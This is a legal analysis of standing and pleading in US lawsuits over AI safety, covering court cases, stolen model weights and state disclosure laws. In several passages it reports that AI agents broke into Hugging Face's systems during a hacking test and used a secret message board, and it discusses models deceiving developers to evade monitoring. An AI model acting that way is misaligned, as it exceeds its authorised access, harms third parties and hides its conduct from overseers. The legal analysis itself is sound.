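On appeal, the Ninth Circuit reached the same result on a different ground in *Luis Sancho v. US Department of Energy* (2010), holding that Wagner lacked standing. Standing required a "credible threat of harm", but he had alleged at most that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences". The court added that he would have lost even with a credible threat, because an order against the American agencies would not have stopped the experiments. CERN had built and controlled the collider, and nobody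 had properly served CERN with the lawsuit.

The Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009) had argued, in a brief for a group of nuclear physicists, two of them Nobel laureates, that the plaintiffs had no injury particular to themselves. The judges instead rejected the claim because the danger was speculative. They did not suggest that a danger to everyone on Earth is too widely shared to count as an injury.

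Wagner's complaint about a missing study resembles a complaint about a skipped AI safety test. Mank (2010), in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, notes that the Ninth Circuit had long been more generous than the D.C. Circuit to plaintiffs who sue over a skipped procedure. Even in the Ninth Circuit, Wagner had to show a credible threat from the project the agencies had failed to study. An AI plaintiff would need evidence, from a source other than the missing test, that the untested model threatens her. But she could avoid Wagner's other problem by suing the developer directly, because the developer controls the model.

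### Whether a huge harm can offset a low probability

Wagner lost even though the injury he feared, the destruction of the Earth, was as large as an injury can be. But his case is weak evidence that size never matters. The appeals court found no credible threat at all, and it would have dismissed the case anyway because CERN was not before it. CERN's safety assessment had concluded that there was "no basis for any concerns" about new particles or forms of matter. The decision is also unpublished, so later courts do not have to follow it.

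Other judges have given more weight to the size of a harm. In *Mountain States Legal Foundation v. Glickman* (1996), the D.C. Circuit wrote that the more drastic an injury is, the smaller the increase in probability a plaintiff has to show. Judge Richardson quoted that sentence in a footnote in *Christopher Holmes v. Elephant Insurance Company* (2025), a Fourth Circuit case about stolen data. He suggested that a "substantial risk" might depend on expected value (the probability of a harm multiplied by its size), but he took no position on whether current law allows this.

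The answer matters in the Fourth Circuit because an earlier decision there requires victims of data theft to show that future misuse is more than 33% likely. If judges applied that figure to every kind of harm, a person with a one-in-four chance of dying in an explosion would lack standing to sue to prevent it. Richardson acknowledged that the figure might apply only to data theft and similar injuries.

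But if the size of the feared harm were enough by itself, anyone could get into court by alleging that something might end the world. *Sancho* and *Glickman* are compatible if a plaintiff must first produce credible evidence of a danger, and a judge then accepts a lower probability when the danger is grave. No court in these cases has adopted that combined test, but it would help plaintiffs suing over AI more than it would have helped Wagner. They can cite the Hugging Face break-in, although it is much stronger evidence that AI agents can attack another company than that they could cause a catastrophe.

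### What thieves do with stolen data

In *Holmes*, four people sued Elephant Insurance on behalf of everyone affected by a breach that exposed nearly 3 million driver's licence numbers. Elephant's website let customers get a quote by typing in a name, address and date of birth, and its system filled in the licence number. The plaintiffs alleged that hackers used this feature in the spring of 2022 to collect other people's numbers. They asked for damages and an order requiring Elephant to improve its security.

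Two of them, Jaime Cardenas and Christopher Holmes, could continue because they said they had found their numbers on the dark web, a part of the internet where people trade anonymously. Trinity Bias and Robert Shaw could not continue because they had not said this.

| Claimed injury | Cardenas and Holmes | Bias and Shaw |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over the licence number | Standing for damages | No standing |
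| Future publication or misuse of the number | No standing | No standing |
| Another break-in at Elephant | No standing | No standing |
| Time spent checking accounts, and distress | Not needed for standing | No standing |

Richardson compared the injury to the one American courts recognise when someone makes another person's private information public. Cardenas's and Holmes's numbers were on the dark web, which anyone with some computer skill can reach, so the two had already lost control of them. As far as the complaint showed, only the hackers had Bias's and Shaw's numbers. The hackers might publish them at any moment, but under *TransUnion* that possibility was too speculative, even though the same hackers had apparently published other people's numbers.

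Cardenas and Holmes also feared that somebody would impersonate them. Richardson reasoned that a criminal would have to pick their numbers out of everything for sale, collect enough other information to build a false identity, and use it before the numbers changed. The plaintiffs had not shown that the combined probability of these steps was above 33%.

That figure comes from *Beck v. McDonald* (2017), in which patients sued a veterans' hospital after the theft of a laptop and four boxes of medical reports. The Fourth Circuit accepted for the sake of argument that a third of the patients would become victims of identity theft. It still found no substantial risk, because the other two thirds would not. The patients had put forward the number themselves, and the court did not derive it from any principle.

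Other appeals courts look at the circumstances of the breach instead of a percentage. *McMorris* (Second Circuit, 2021) and *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (Third Circuit, 2022) are among the leading decisions. As Richardson describes this group of cases, the factors include:

- whether the thieves deliberately went after the data, since a burglar who takes a laptop may only want the laptop;
- whether the stolen data has appeared on the dark web;
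- how sensitive the data is and how easily the victim can replace it, a consideration that *McMorris* stressed because criminals can do little with a number that the victim has cancelled.

### How far the appeals courts disagree

Appeals courts disagree about whether publishing an ordinary fact causes an injury. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, this question recurs when leaked information is not embarrassing. In a 2023 case almost identical to *Holmes*, the Seventh Circuit held that a licence number is neutral information and that exposing it causes no concrete harm. Richardson disagreed, partly because Congress passed a law protecting licence records. He said the First, Second and Third Circuits supported his view because they had found concrete injuries in similar situations.

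Courts also disagree about how likely future misuse of stolen data must be to give standing. The First, Second, Seventh and D.C. Circuits have each found an imminent risk after a hack, in cases involving pharmacy records, Social Security numbers, credit cards and health insurance numbers. Richardson complained that these courts had not worked through the events that must occur before a particular person is harmed. In his view, many such decisions implicitly require only a reasonable probability, the standard that the majority in *Clapper* had rejected.

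His criticism is fair within limits, but his own method is hard for plaintiffs to satisfy because they have no way of finding out what the hackers intend to do with the data before filing a complaint. For now, the theft of the same record could give a person standing in Washington but not in Virginia. Bloomberg Law's *Elephant Insurance Faces Revived Class Suit Over License Hack* (2025) reports that *Holmes* deepened disagreements among appeals courts on two issues.

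### From stolen data to stolen weights

The nearest comparison to a suit brought before a theft is the request in *Holmes* for an order requiring Elephant to hire security auditors, delete customer data it no longer used and train its staff. Richardson refused to let the plaintiffs pursue this, although hackers had already taken their data once. Like Adolph Lyons, they had not shown that the harm was likely to recur, because they had given no reason to think that hackers would choose Elephant again or that a new break-in would expose their own information.

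A member of the public who wants a developer to secure its weights has a weaker case than people whose data was stolen, because no theft has happened. Decisions from the appeals courts more willing to find standing don't help her much either, since the personal data had already got out in every one that Richardson lists. She would need evidence that somebody is trying to steal these weights now, and would still have to show that the thief would use them against her.

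Once an advanced model's weights have been stolen, the factors from the data cases mostly favour the plaintiff. The thief almost certainly targeted the weights. If he publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run the model. The developer cannot cancel the stolen copy as a bank cancels a card, although the model may become less dangerous as defences improve.

Even so, publication would not injure her as it injured Cardenas and Holmes, because they lost control of their own private information and the weights are the developer's secret. The exception would be a person whose private details the model could reproduce from its training data. Everyone else would have to rely on the risk of future misuse, and the *Holmes* test for that is very hard to meet.

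She would fail by a wide margin under the invented figures from the calculation for stolen weights, which assume a 5% chance that a theft leads to a mass attack and an attack that harms 1 person in 1,000. Once the theft has happened, each person's risk is 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. The Fourth Circuit's 33% is about 6,600 times higher. Even if an attack were certain, each person's risk would be 1 in 1,000, which is still 330 times lower than 33%. An organisation with 500,000 members would expect 25 of them to be injured after the theft, or 500 if an attack were certain, so it would do much better in a court that considered the total expected harm.

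The theft also changes what a court could usefully order. Better security at the developer would not affect the copy the thief already has. The plaintiff would instead have to ask for a remedy such as warnings to likely targets or technical help for the people defending them, and she would need a law that entitles her to it.

After someone misuses an AI system, a hospital whose computers stop working has a concrete injury, and so does a patient who suffers as a result. They can seek damages if they can trace the injury to the developer. Christopher Holmes failed to show such a link for one of his claims. He said he had received more spam calls and texts since the Elephant hack, but the stolen data did not include phone numbers, so the court would not trace them to the hack.

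The victim of an attack with stolen model weights must show more causal links: that the attackers used an AI model, that it was this developer's model, and that they used the stolen copy rather than an ordinary customer account. The attackers will not disclose this, and the developer may not know it.

The developer would probably reply that it was a victim too. Elephant argued that it had disclosed nothing and that hackers had taken the numbers from it. Richardson held that this did not affect whether the plaintiffs had suffered an injury, although it could matter later to whether Elephant is liable. The same reasoning would stop a developer from denying the injury merely because a thief caused it. The hospital would still have to prove that the developer's poor security contributed to the attack.

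### Why stolen weights do not identify the victims

Elephant knew whose licence numbers the hackers had taken, so it notified each person and offered a year of free credit monitoring. A stolen database of personal records is in effect a list of possible victims, and a judge can assess how likely each person on it is to suffer harm. Model weights don't identify the people their theft might harm, so a developer that discovered a theft would not know whom to notify.

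The factors from the data cases help courts estimate whether thieves will use what they stole. They don't help identify the victims, because the stolen records already contained the victims' names. A stolen AI model doesn't reveal whom criminals will attack with it, so a court could accept that they will certainly use the model and still find that no particular plaintiff faces a substantial risk.

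Evidence about the thief could partly fill this gap. If the weights went to a criminal group that had repeatedly attacked one chain of hospitals, that chain could argue that it was a likely next target. Its position would be closer to that of someone whose data was stolen, especially in a court that does not insist on 33%. A government that stole the weights might have a record of hacking particular exiles or journalists. Plaintiffs like these would have to identify the thief soon enough for a court to act before the attack.

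## Why the first suits over AI safety were dismissed

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer representing himself, sued over the dangers of advanced AI and asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company made them safer. In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed his complaint because he lacked standing. Judges in California dismissed two privacy suits against AI companies in 2024 and 2026 for some of the same reasons.

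### What Hunt asked for

Hunt had worked on AI policy for several years. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he wrote that he had spent two years trying to get Hawaii's legislators to regulate AI, and that their bills had died early. He sued on 6 May 2025 and filed an amended complaint two weeks later. It made five claims, all under state law:

- public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares;
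- breach of the public trust, a doctrine that requires Hawaii to protect its natural resources;
- defective design of a product;
- failure to warn about a product's dangers;
- negligent design.

A federal court can hear state-law claims when the two sides come from different states, but the plaintiff must still meet federal standing rules.

Hunt asked for an order barring OpenAI from offering its products in Hawaii until it could demonstrate "comprehensive safety measures". He was more specific in Scientific American, where he wanted OpenAI to restore its commitment to spend 20% of its resources on safety research, follow its published safety plan and reform its governance. He said OpenAI had endorsed these standards and then failed to keep them.

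Hunt's suit resembled the example of the abandoned framework. His complaint alleged that OpenAI had removed important protections against misinformation in April 2025, contrary to its earlier commitments. The court mentioned this allegation in its summary of the facts but did not treat a broken commitment as an injury to Hunt.

In June, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025), the company argued that Hunt lacked a sufficient injury and that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product. It also argued that a court could not settle the policy questions the case raised. The court ruled on standing and did not decide that last argument.

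### How the court ruled

The court first found that no injury to Hunt was imminent. It quoted eight passages from the complaint that relied on words such as "could", "may" and "potential". Hunt alleged, for example, that AI could eliminate professional jobs in Hawaii and may misrepresent Hawaiian culture. The court held that these harms depended on a long chain of possibilities and were not "certainly impending", the phrase from *Clapper*.

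The order does not mention the more generous "substantial risk" test from *Susan B. Anthony List*. The complaint would probably have failed that test too, because Hunt had not shown how likely he was to suffer any of the harms. But an honest complaint about a future danger has to say that something "may" happen. A plaintiff can still use the word if she adds facts that let a judge estimate the risk, such as earlier incidents, the developer's own test results or evidence of an attempted theft.

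The court also found the economic and social harms too general to be concrete. It found that they did not affect Hunt personally, since he had not explained why AI threatened him differently from other people in Hawaii.

Hunt answered that his expertise and long advocacy set him apart, citing decisions of the Hawaii Supreme Court. The federal court replied that Article III is stricter. It relied on *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1988), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a plaintiff's computer expertise did not give him a stake in the case, and on *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held the same of an organisation's long-standing concern with an issue. An AI researcher therefore needs an injury of her own to sue, even if she may be a valuable witness to the danger.

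The court found no redressability because competitors could go on offering comparable systems in Hawaii even if OpenAI left, and Hunt had not explained how the order would solve the problems he described. He argued that restraining a major contributor to a problem is enough, citing *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), a climate case. The court distinguished that case because Congress had given the plaintiffs there a procedural right to challenge the agency, which relaxed the usual requirements.

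The court dismissed the public trust claim permanently because the doctrine binds the state and its agencies rather than private companies. Hunt pointed out that government bodies in Hawaii use OpenAI's systems, but he had not sued any of them. The court let him rewrite the other four claims because he could "conceivably" plead a real injury. It also warned that because he is a lawyer, he would not get the lenient reading that courts give to other people who represent themselves.

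Hunt filed a second amended complaint in October 2025 and again asked for an order against OpenAI. On 9 October the judge told the company to respond (Mealey's, *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order*, 2025). OpenAI replied that the harms were still only potential and that an order against it alone would not prevent them (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction*, 2025). The legal research service midpage listed no further ruling as of February 2026, and no press report of one has turned up.

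### Whether a suit over hidden work would do better

Hunt sued over products that people in Hawaii used every day, and he still could not show that they had harmed him. Injury is even harder to show for a person suing over hidden development work, because the model she fears may never have reached her or anyone she knows.

The plaintiff could make a stronger case for redressability if she asked for an order about the developer's own conduct. If OpenAI left Hawaii, its customers could switch to another company's chatbot. But an order to protect a set of model weights would not make any other developer's weights easier to steal, and only the developer that holds those weights can secure them.

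Much depends on how the plaintiff describes the injury. Suppose five developers each create an independent 2% chance per year that their agents will break into a particular hospital. The chance of at least one break-in that year is about 9.6%. A court order that eliminated the risk from one developer would lower it to about 7.8%.

| Injury the hospital pleads | Risk before the order | Risk after the order |
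|---|---|---|
| A break-in by any developer's agents | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| A break-in by this developer's agents | 2% | 0% |

The hospital can show a larger risk if it uses the broader description, but the order leaves most of that risk in place. The order removes all of the risk under the narrower description, but a judge is less likely to find a 2% chance imminent. The hospital could plead both descriptions. It could also argue that a partial reduction in risk is enough, citing *Diamond*, which the Supreme Court decided three months before the *Hunt* order. The Hawaii court did not discuss that case.

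The developer might reply that if it slows down to run more tests, a less careful rival will overtake it. This objection is weaker than the one in *Hunt*, where the rivals' products were already on sale, because it relies on a prediction about what other companies will choose to do.

Florida's attorney general has since asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models unless a third party has approved its safeguards, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. That order would apply to development itself, whereas Hunt's request was about where OpenAI sold its models, even though his concern was how it built them.

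### The two privacy suits

The Hawaii court also cited *Cousart v. OpenAI LP*, which it described as a case about AI's risks to humanity. Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in Northern California, had dismissed that case in May 2024. The plaintiffs were in fact software engineers who accused OpenAI of breaking privacy laws, as Hughes (2024) reported in *OpenAI gets dismissal of privacy lawsuit filed by software engineers*. The original 121-page *Class Action Complaint* (2023) challenged OpenAI's collection of data from websites and from its own users.

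Chhabria objected to how the plaintiffs had written their complaint. The complaint had more than three pages on copyright, although they had made no copyright claim, and it included policy grievances that he thought federal courts could not resolve. He told them that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting" (ciplawyer.cn, 2024). He also found it "nearly impossible" to tell whether the claims were adequate (Konnath, 2024, *Microsoft, OpenAI Beat Overstuffed Privacy Suit, For Now*).

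*Cousart* is therefore weak authority on standing, because a judge who cannot work out what a plaintiff is claiming has not decided whether she was injured. But it is a useful warning to anyone suing over AI safety who is tempted to begin with a long discussion of the future of humanity.

The Gemini case, *Thele v. Google LLC*, was decided on standing. The plaintiffs alleged that Google had switched on Gemini, its AI model, by default in its email, chat and video-call services, where users had previously had to opt in. They said that Gemini "could have" gathered financial, medical and employment information from their private messages. Judge Noel Wise, also in Northern California, dismissed their amended complaint on 7 July 2026 because they had not identified any personal data that Gemini had actually accessed or used.

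Wen, a lawyer at a firm that defends technology companies, concludes from the ruling that a plaintiff must plausibly allege what an AI tool did, not only what it could do. A defence lawyer has reason to read the ruling broadly, but a developer sued over a skipped safety test is likely to quote it. Google is far better placed than its users to know what Gemini read. Wise gave the plaintiffs 21 days to amend their complaint, according to Citizen Digital's *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims*, but the extra time does not help them if they cannot get the facts.

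Wise also held that the plaintiffs could not seek an injunction, partly because they could end any future risk by turning the feature off. This part of the ruling is less of an obstacle to suits over hidden AI development, because a member of the public cannot turn off a model that a developer runs on its own computers.

### Faults to look for in a complaint

The three orders suggest a checklist for anyone drafting or assessing a complaint over hidden work.

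| Fault | How it appeared | How it might appear in a suit over hidden work |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is only a possibility | *Hunt*: AI "could" eliminate jobs | Thieves could use stolen weights against hospitals, but there is no evidence that anyone is trying to steal them |
| An ability takes the place of an event | *Thele*: what Gemini "could have" read | The untested model may be able to break into computers, but has not done so |
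| The harm belongs to a community | *Hunt*: the state's economy, culture and elections | The victim is "the public" or "humanity" |
| Expertise takes the place of a stake | *Hunt*: his career in AI policy | The plaintiff describes her research on AI risk but no injury |
| The order would not remove the threat | *Hunt*: rival companies would carry on | The order would require a test but no action on the result |
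| Policy arguments bury the claims | *Cousart*: copyright pages with no copyright claim | A long history of the developer's broken promises, with no claim based on them |

Redrafting alone can fix only the last fault, excessive length. A lawyer can cut a complaint from 121 pages to 20 in a week, but changing "could" to "will" doesn't help without facts to support it. If the harm is to a community as a whole, or the plaintiff relies only on her expertise, the case may need a different plaintiff.

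Fixing one defect in standing can also create another. Suppose Hunt had found an accountant in Honolulu whose employer had replaced her with ChatGPT. Her injury would be concrete, personal, and already suffered. But the employer's choice would complicate tracing the injury to OpenAI, and better safety testing there would not give her back her job. To support an order about safety, the injury must be one that unsafe development caused or will cause, such as a break-in by the developer's AI agents.

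### What 559 federal opinions contain

Three trial-court orders are a small sample, and they do not bind other judges. *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) covers far more opinions. Yu, Hutson and two colleagues at the University of Washington searched GovInfo, the US government's official document website, for federal court opinions that used "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" in their first ten pages. They reported 727 results from a search that ended in April 2026. One researcher read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, leaving 559 opinions from 2006 onwards.

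The team developed its categories by starting with law professor Ryan Calo's list of AI policy problems and revising it while reading five random batches of ten cases. GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, then sorted the remaining opinions. Two people checked a random 50 by hand, and the agreement score was 0.86, where 1 would be perfect.

| Category | Opinions | Share | Typical dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
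| AI in legal proceedings | 217 | 38.8% | A party files a document written by AI |
| Intellectual property | 135 | 24.2% | A developer trains a model on copyrighted work |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 15.4% | A company exaggerates what its AI can do |
| Data protection | 43 | 7.7% | An app collects face scans without consent |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | 6.8% | Negligent use of AI leads to an injury |
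| Justice and equity | 22 | 3.9% | Hiring software discriminates by age |
| Anti-competition | 18 | 3.2% | A technology company tries to monopolise a market |

These counts add up to 559, but the paper also gives percentages based on a total of 469, so the shares are approximate. In the largest category, AI is usually just a tool someone used in the lawsuit. Excluding that category leaves 342 opinions, and companies were the defendants in 77% of them.

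Yu and Hutson found no litigation that belonged in the "Safety and Certification" category of Calo's list, although Hunt had sued over AI safety in 2025. The categories largely follow the legal claims that people make, and Hunt's were for nuisance and defective products, so a suit like his would probably count as harmful conduct or consumer protection. The finding suggests that US law offers no distinct claim for unsafe AI development.

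Yu and Hutson also compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and failures. About 26% of its incidents (261) concerned the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, a category with no clear counterpart among those used for the court opinions. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because a single researcher matched the two sets of categories and a failure can lead to an ordinary negligence claim. Yu and Hutson suggest that near misses rarely reach court because negligence law usually requires actual harm.

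The paper concludes that standing and arbitration "often" ended cases before a court could consider the harm. Arbitration is a private process that many companies' terms of service require customers to use instead of suing. The conclusion fits *Hunt* and *Thele*, but the paper does not count how many cases ended for either reason, so "often" could mean a tenth of the cases or half of them. It used GPT-5 to extract the parties' arguments and describes that part of the work as exploratory.

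The search missed some disputes. It could not find opinions that used the word "algorithm" throughout, cases in state courts, or cases that settled before any written opinion. It also could not find people who never sued after their lawyers advised them that they had no standing. Such people may be especially common among those worried about hidden development work, since their claims are the easiest to dismiss.

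## Getting enough facts about hidden work to bring a claim

A plaintiff needs facts to allege that something did happen, rather than that it could have, and when the development work is hidden, the developer has nearly all of them. Discovery would produce them, but it normally begins only after the judge has refused to dismiss the complaint, and the judge will dismiss a complaint that contains too few facts. She therefore needs to get enough facts without discovery, from the developer's publications, an employee or an outside investigator.

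### What a complaint must contain

A complaint must now contain enough facts to make its claim plausible, a standard set by two U.S. Supreme Court cases about decisions made out of the plaintiffs' sight. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet customers alleged that the regional phone companies had secretly agreed to stay out of one another's territory. The customers knew that the companies had not competed, but they had no direct evidence of an agreement. The Court ruled against them because each company might have had its own reasons for not expanding. The majority worried that under a more lenient rule, defendants would settle weak claims to avoid the cost of discovery.

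In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), Iqbal, a Pakistani man whom federal officers had detained after the attacks of 11 September 2001, sued the attorney general and the director of the FBI. He alleged that they had approved harsh conditions for detainees because of race, religion or national origin. Five justices held that a judge should set aside allegations that only state a conclusion, then ask whether the remaining facts plausibly suggest unlawful conduct. They treated Iqbal's account of the two officials' motives as a conclusion. The decision concerns the cause of action, but federal appeals courts now generally test the facts alleged to show standing in the same way.

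Under this standard, an allegation that a developer "failed to test its model adequately" does very little to support a claim. Suppose instead that the plaintiff can cite three public facts. The developer promised in its safety framework to run a hacking test before any wide internal use. In March, an executive told a conference that all the company's engineers were using the new model. The developer's report, published with the model in June, dates the first hacking test to May. A judge could infer that the developer skipped the promised test, although no outsider saw it happen. The plaintiff would still need other facts to show that the skipped test threatened her.

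Courts make some allowance for secrecy. In *Arista Records v. Doe 3* (2010), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, held that a plaintiff may allege a fact "on information and belief" when the defendant controls the evidence. She still needs some basis for the belief. This rule helps if she alleges that a developer skipped a test, because only the developer knows which tests it ran. It helps much less if she alleges that model weights are poorly secured, because the harm depends on what a future thief would do, and the developer does not know that either. If she claims the developer lied about following its framework, a stricter rule for fraud requires her to specify who made the statement, when, and why it was false.

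### Discovery before the judge rules, or before a lawsuit

A judge can allow limited discovery about standing when the two sides dispute the facts behind it. For example, a company hacked by AI agents might ask for the logs of a developer it suspects. The company would usually have to identify the missing fact and explain why the developer's records are likely to contain it. The developer can often avoid this discovery by arguing that the alleged facts, even if true, do not amount to an injury. In *Hunt*, the judge concluded from the complaint alone that the feared harms were speculative.

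A victim who does not know who attacked her can sue a "John Doe" and ask for early subpoenas to identify him. The record companies in *Arista* did this to identify people sharing music over a university's network. If OpenAI had kept quiet in July, Hugging Face could have tried the same, with subpoenas to the online services the agents had used. It would have identified OpenAI only if those services had records pointing to the company.

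Discovery is harder to get before filing a lawsuit. Rule 27 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a person who expects to sue, but cannot do so yet, ask for a deposition, in which a witness answers questions under oath. The rule exists to preserve evidence that might otherwise be lost, so she must describe the facts she wants to establish. For example, it could help her preserve the testimony of a dying engineer who had already told her about a skipped test. Courts generally do not let people use the rule to find out whether they have a claim.

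Texas is much more permissive. Its Rule 202 allows a deposition to investigate a possible claim if the judge finds that the likely benefit outweighs the burden or expense. Other states fall in between.

| Rule | Can a person use it to find out whether she has a claim? | What else it allows or requires |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Rule 27 | Generally no | Preserves evidence she can already describe |
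| Texas Rule 202 | Yes | The judge must weigh the benefit against the burden |
| Illinois Supreme Court Rule 224 | No | Lets her identify who may be responsible for an injury |
| New York CPLR 3102(c) | Generally no | She must already have facts that support a claim |
| California Code of Civil Procedure 2035.010 | No | Also forbids using it to identify defendants |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, the least helpful state in the table. Filing in Texas instead may not work, because the Texas Supreme Court held in *In re Doe (Trooper)* (2014) that a court cannot order a Rule 202 deposition unless it has jurisdiction over the potential defendant. A California developer could object that the possible claim has nothing to do with Texas. Shareholders can sometimes inspect company records without suing first, but most people who fear a developer's models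 do not own its shares.

### What California makes developers disclose

A person who cannot question a developer must start with what the developer has to publish. The main American law requiring such publication is California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

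These large developers must publish two kinds of document:

- A safety framework, which describes among other things how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights and manages risks from internal use. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
- A transparency report, due when the developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. It must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part that outside evaluators played.

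The developer may redact either document to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years. A plaintiff who reaches discovery therefore knows that an unredacted copy exists and can ask for it.

Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public cannot obtain the internal-use summaries or the incident reports through California's public records law. From 2027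 the office will publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, but it must combine the information and remove names.

| Situation | What the developer must disclose | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly secured weights | Its general security practices for unreleased weights | The public, with redactions |
| The skipped test | A summary of any assessment of internal use | The state |
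| The break-in | Possibly nothing | The state, if the break-in counts as a critical safety incident |
| The abandoned framework | A formal change to the framework, with reasons | The public |

The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evade its developer's control. A theft of weights is a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury, or in harm on the catastrophic scale. A developer that discovers a theft before anyone has used the weights need not report it under this definition, although a warning would be most useful to possible victims at that point.

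The law has a similar gap when a developer skips a test. A developer must summarise "any assessment" of internal use, so if it made none, it may have nothing to send. Outsiders are more likely to notice the skipped test if the developer later releases the model, because they can then compare the transparency report with the framework. If the developer never offers the model to anyone outside, it doesn't have to produce a transparency report.

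OpenAI might not have had to report the July break-in. The incident caused no known death or injury, and nothing suggests that Hugging Face's losses came near $1 billion. The remaining category of reportable incident covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents used a secret message board during a test of their hacking ability, so the category may fit, but a lawyer could dispute each condition. OpenAI discovered its role on 20 July and told the public the next day. Even if the category applied, OpenAI would have had until 4 August, 15 days after the discovery, to make a confidential report.

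SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, but not to announce when it has failed to. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties for noncompliance, which can reach $1 million. A materially false statement about compliance is a separate violation, unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. A developer that has quietly dropped a safeguard can therefore avoid this second violation by not mentioning the safeguard, and an outsider will learn of the change only if someone discloses it.

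### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that the draft imposed broad duties without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026, she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical in the two states, and the definition of catastrophic risk is also the same.

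In New York, the public will therefore learn little about the four situations that it could not learn in California. Developers will also report critical safety incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. According to Hochul's announcement of the law, they will have 72 hours to do so, compared with 15 days in California, but the reports will still go to an agency rather than to the public. The office can write rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. This may be the more important difference, because rules could require more detailed reports than the act itself describes.

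Both laws depend largely on developers to describe their own conduct. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their safety protocols. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee set 2030 as the starting date to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted law does not include the audits. Illinois has since included audits, beginning in 2028, in its own law, SB 315.

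An auditor with access to test records could discover a skipped test or an abandoned framework that the developer would not disclose voluntarily. How much this helps a plaintiff depends on what is made public. A plaintiff could cite a published finding that the developer skipped a particular test in a particular month, but a one-line statement that the developer "substantially complied" would help the developer. Audits could also reveal poor security for model weights, but an auditor would have good reason to keep the details secret because publishing them could help thieves.

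### Employees who speak up

Employees can disclose a skipped test or an abandoned framework while there is still time to act. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for speaking up, or use a contract to prevent it, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and can make a losing developer pay her attorney's fees.

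Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The developer must update the employee every month and its officers and directors every quarter, except any officer or director the employee accuses.

This part of SB 53 covers few of the people who might know about a hidden risk. A programmer who notices that model weights are on an unprotected server probably does not work in risk management, so she would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report a suspected violation of law to the authorities. SB 53 makes that law easier to use, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework now violates a statute. Before 2026, breaking the framework might not have violated any law.

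SB 53's whistleblower protections also do little to get information to a plaintiff. The law protects employees who report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the problem. It does not list journalists or possible victims as recipients, and reports to the state are exempt from the public records law.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also gives a person immunity under trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets disclosed in court documents filed under seal. The developer might still try to sue the person for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Lawyers in securities cases often base complaints on accounts from unnamed former employees, and judges may accept such an account if the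 complaint describes the person's job well enough to show that they would have known the facts.

A wider bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees and contractors nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. It would cover reports of security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, so it would protect a worker who reported poorly secured model weights before any theft had occurred.

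### Voluntary reports and outside investigations

The most detailed public account of hidden development work came from OpenAI, which disclosed it mostly by choice. Its reports on the July break-in contain the facts that a complaint needs under *Twombly* and *Iqbal*: dates, the number of servers, the credentials that agents used and the warnings that staff received. Courts usually admit a company's own statements as evidence against it, so the reports could also help a plaintiff at trial.

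When a developer reports voluntarily, it decides how much to disclose. OpenAI did not ask the outside researchers to examine the warnings of May and June. Those warnings matter most to a claim that OpenAI was careless, because they concern what it knew before the attack. A plaintiff could use OpenAI's report to plead the warnings, but she would need discovery to check whether the report left anything out.

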